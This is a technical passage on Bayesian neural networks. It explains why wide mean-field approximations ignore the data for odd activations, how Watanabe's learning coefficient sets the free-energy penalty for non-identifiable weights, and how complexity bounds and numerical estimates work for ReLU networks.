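Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that mean-field inference fails in a more extreme way for tanh and other odd activation functions (those with φ(−t) = −φ(t)). For any fixed dataset with Gaussian noise, the predictions of the best mean-field fit converge to those of the prior as the width grows, although the exact posterior's predictions do not.

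The proof for one hidden layer uses two facts. First, the KL term of the best fit stays below a bound that does not depend on the width M, because otherwise the prior would be a better choice. Second, when weights are independent, a neuron's average contribution to the output is the average of its outgoing weight times the average of its activation. For an odd activation function, both averages are zero under the prior, and moving them away from zero increases the KL term. The network divides its output by √M, so the largest possible change in the average prediction shrinks like 1/√M.

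In an experiment with two data points with target values −1 and 1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's average prediction at widths above 1,000. On the concrete data, the test error rose with width. The proven bounds are much too loose to predict these numbers.

The theorem doesn't hold for ReLU, whose average activation is positive under the prior. Small shifts in many outgoing weights can therefore add up. But a similar calculation shows what a wide mean-field ReLU network can still lose. With one input and no biases, σ(wx) = (wx + |wx|)/2, so the part of the average prediction proportional to x is

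x(μ₁ν₁ + … + μ_Mν_M) / (2√M),

where μ_m and ν_m are the means of neuron m's two weights. The sum in parentheses can't exceed the KL term, so this part vanishes as M grows. Since 6σ(x) = 3x + 3|x|, a very wide fit could learn the second term but would lose the first.

In a sampled posterior, each weight on its own can be distributed much as in the prior, while correlations between the weights let the network fit the data, as in the linear example. Mean-field inference sets these correlations to zero. Kobialka and colleagues found intricate correlations in the posterior samples of both networks they examined, and no sign that the samples were unaffected by the data. Their networks were far from the infinite-width limit, but the table above compares mean-field inference with MCMC at the same network size, and mean-field inference had larger errors on all four datasets.

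### Why counting weights overstates complexity

The *Bayesian free energy* F is minus the logarithm of the likelihood averaged over the prior. Statisticians use it to compare models, and a lower value is better. For an identifiable model with d parameters that contains the truth, under standard regularity conditions and for large n, its average is approximately

nS + (d/2) log n,

where S is the part due to noise, the same for every model. The second term is a penalty for complexity. With n examples, the data can distinguish two values of a parameter that differ by about 1/√n, so the share of the prior that still fits well shrinks like n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of this share is (d/2) log n.

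This count no longer holds when weights are non-identifiable, because the data do not narrow the posterior along the flat directions. Sumio Watanabe showed that the *learning coefficient* λ then replaces d/2. The share of prior probability on weights that fit the data well shrinks like n^(−λ), apart from possible logarithmic factors.

In the model y = wax + noise, with a true product wa = 6, the weights that fit n examples well satisfy |wa − 6| < 1/√n, up to a constant. They form a strip around the curve wa = 6 that gets thinner as n grows but not shorter, so its prior probability shrinks like n^(−1/2). Going from 100 to 10,000 examples makes this probability 10 times smaller, whereas it would become 100 times smaller if both parameters were identifiable. The log marginal likelihood therefore has a penalty of ½ log n instead of the usual (d/2) log n, which is log n for d = 2 parameters. At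 n = 10,000, the penalty is 4.6 instead of 9.2.

The coefficient λ isn't always half the rank of J, either. For the one-weight model with output u² and target 0, J is zero at the solution, so half its rank is 0. Fitting the data still requires u² to be below about 1/√n, which means |u| below about n^(−1/4), so λ = ¼. A direction that is flat only to first order therefore adds to λ, but less than the ½ added by a fully determined direction.

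λ also determines the prediction error when n is large. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the Bayesian prediction is then about λ/n, so redundant weights that leave λ unchanged do not make the predictions worse.

### Bounds for ReLU networks

Watanabe's theory assumes that the likelihood is an analytic function of the weights, but with ReLU it isn't. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, therefore bound the prior probability of the good weights directly. They assume that a smaller ReLU network generated the data. In the larger network, they give surplus neurons negative weights and biases, which keep them off, and extra layers positive ones, which make them linear. These weights can vary over a whole range, so only the weights that correspond to the true network have to be precise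 to within 1/√n.

If the inputs are bounded or never negative, the coefficient is at most half the number of parameters in the true network, however wide or deep the larger network is. For unbounded inputs, a surplus neuron in the first hidden layer generally switches on somewhere, so the construction must also keep that neuron's outgoing weights close to zero. The bound then grows with the width of that layer.

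For example, suppose the true network has five inputs, five hidden neurons and one output, with biases, and the fitted network has 40 hidden neurons:

| Measure of complexity | Value |
|---|---|
| half the fitted network's 281 parameters | 140.5 |
| bound for unbounded inputs | 35.5 |
| bound for bounded inputs | 18 |
| bound for bounded inputs, using rescaling | 15.5 |

The last row goes beyond the theorem by accounting for rescaling, which leaves one direction free for each of the true network's five neurons. So only 31 of the network's 36 parameters have to be precise.

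These are upper bounds for a fixed architecture and growing n, and the constant they leave out can depend strongly on width. In the bias-free network for 6σ(x), with 100 neurons and inputs on both sides of zero, the coefficient is ½ if all incoming weights are positive, because only the slope on the right has to match. But under a standard Gaussian prior, all 100 are positive with probability 2^(−100). If their signs are mixed, both slopes have to match, so the coefficient is 1, but such weights are so much more common that they dominate until n exceeds 10⁵⁰. For any real dataset, the penalty therefore grows like log n, which is twice the rate given by the limiting coefficient but still far below the 100 log n obtained by counting weights.

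The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the true function, or approximate it so closely that the difference is negligible at the given n. This assumption is not guaranteed to hold for real data.

For trained networks, researchers estimate the coefficient numerically. In 2023 Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei proposed a local version that describes the neighborhood of one solution. They sample weights near the solution, dividing the log-likelihood by log n, then multiply the average rise in the loss per example by n/log n. For y = wax + noise, the steep direction contributes ½ to the result and the flat direction contributes nothing. The estimate depends on how well the sampler explores the flat directions and how strongly it holds the weights near the solution. For large ReLU networks there is usually no exact value to compare it with.
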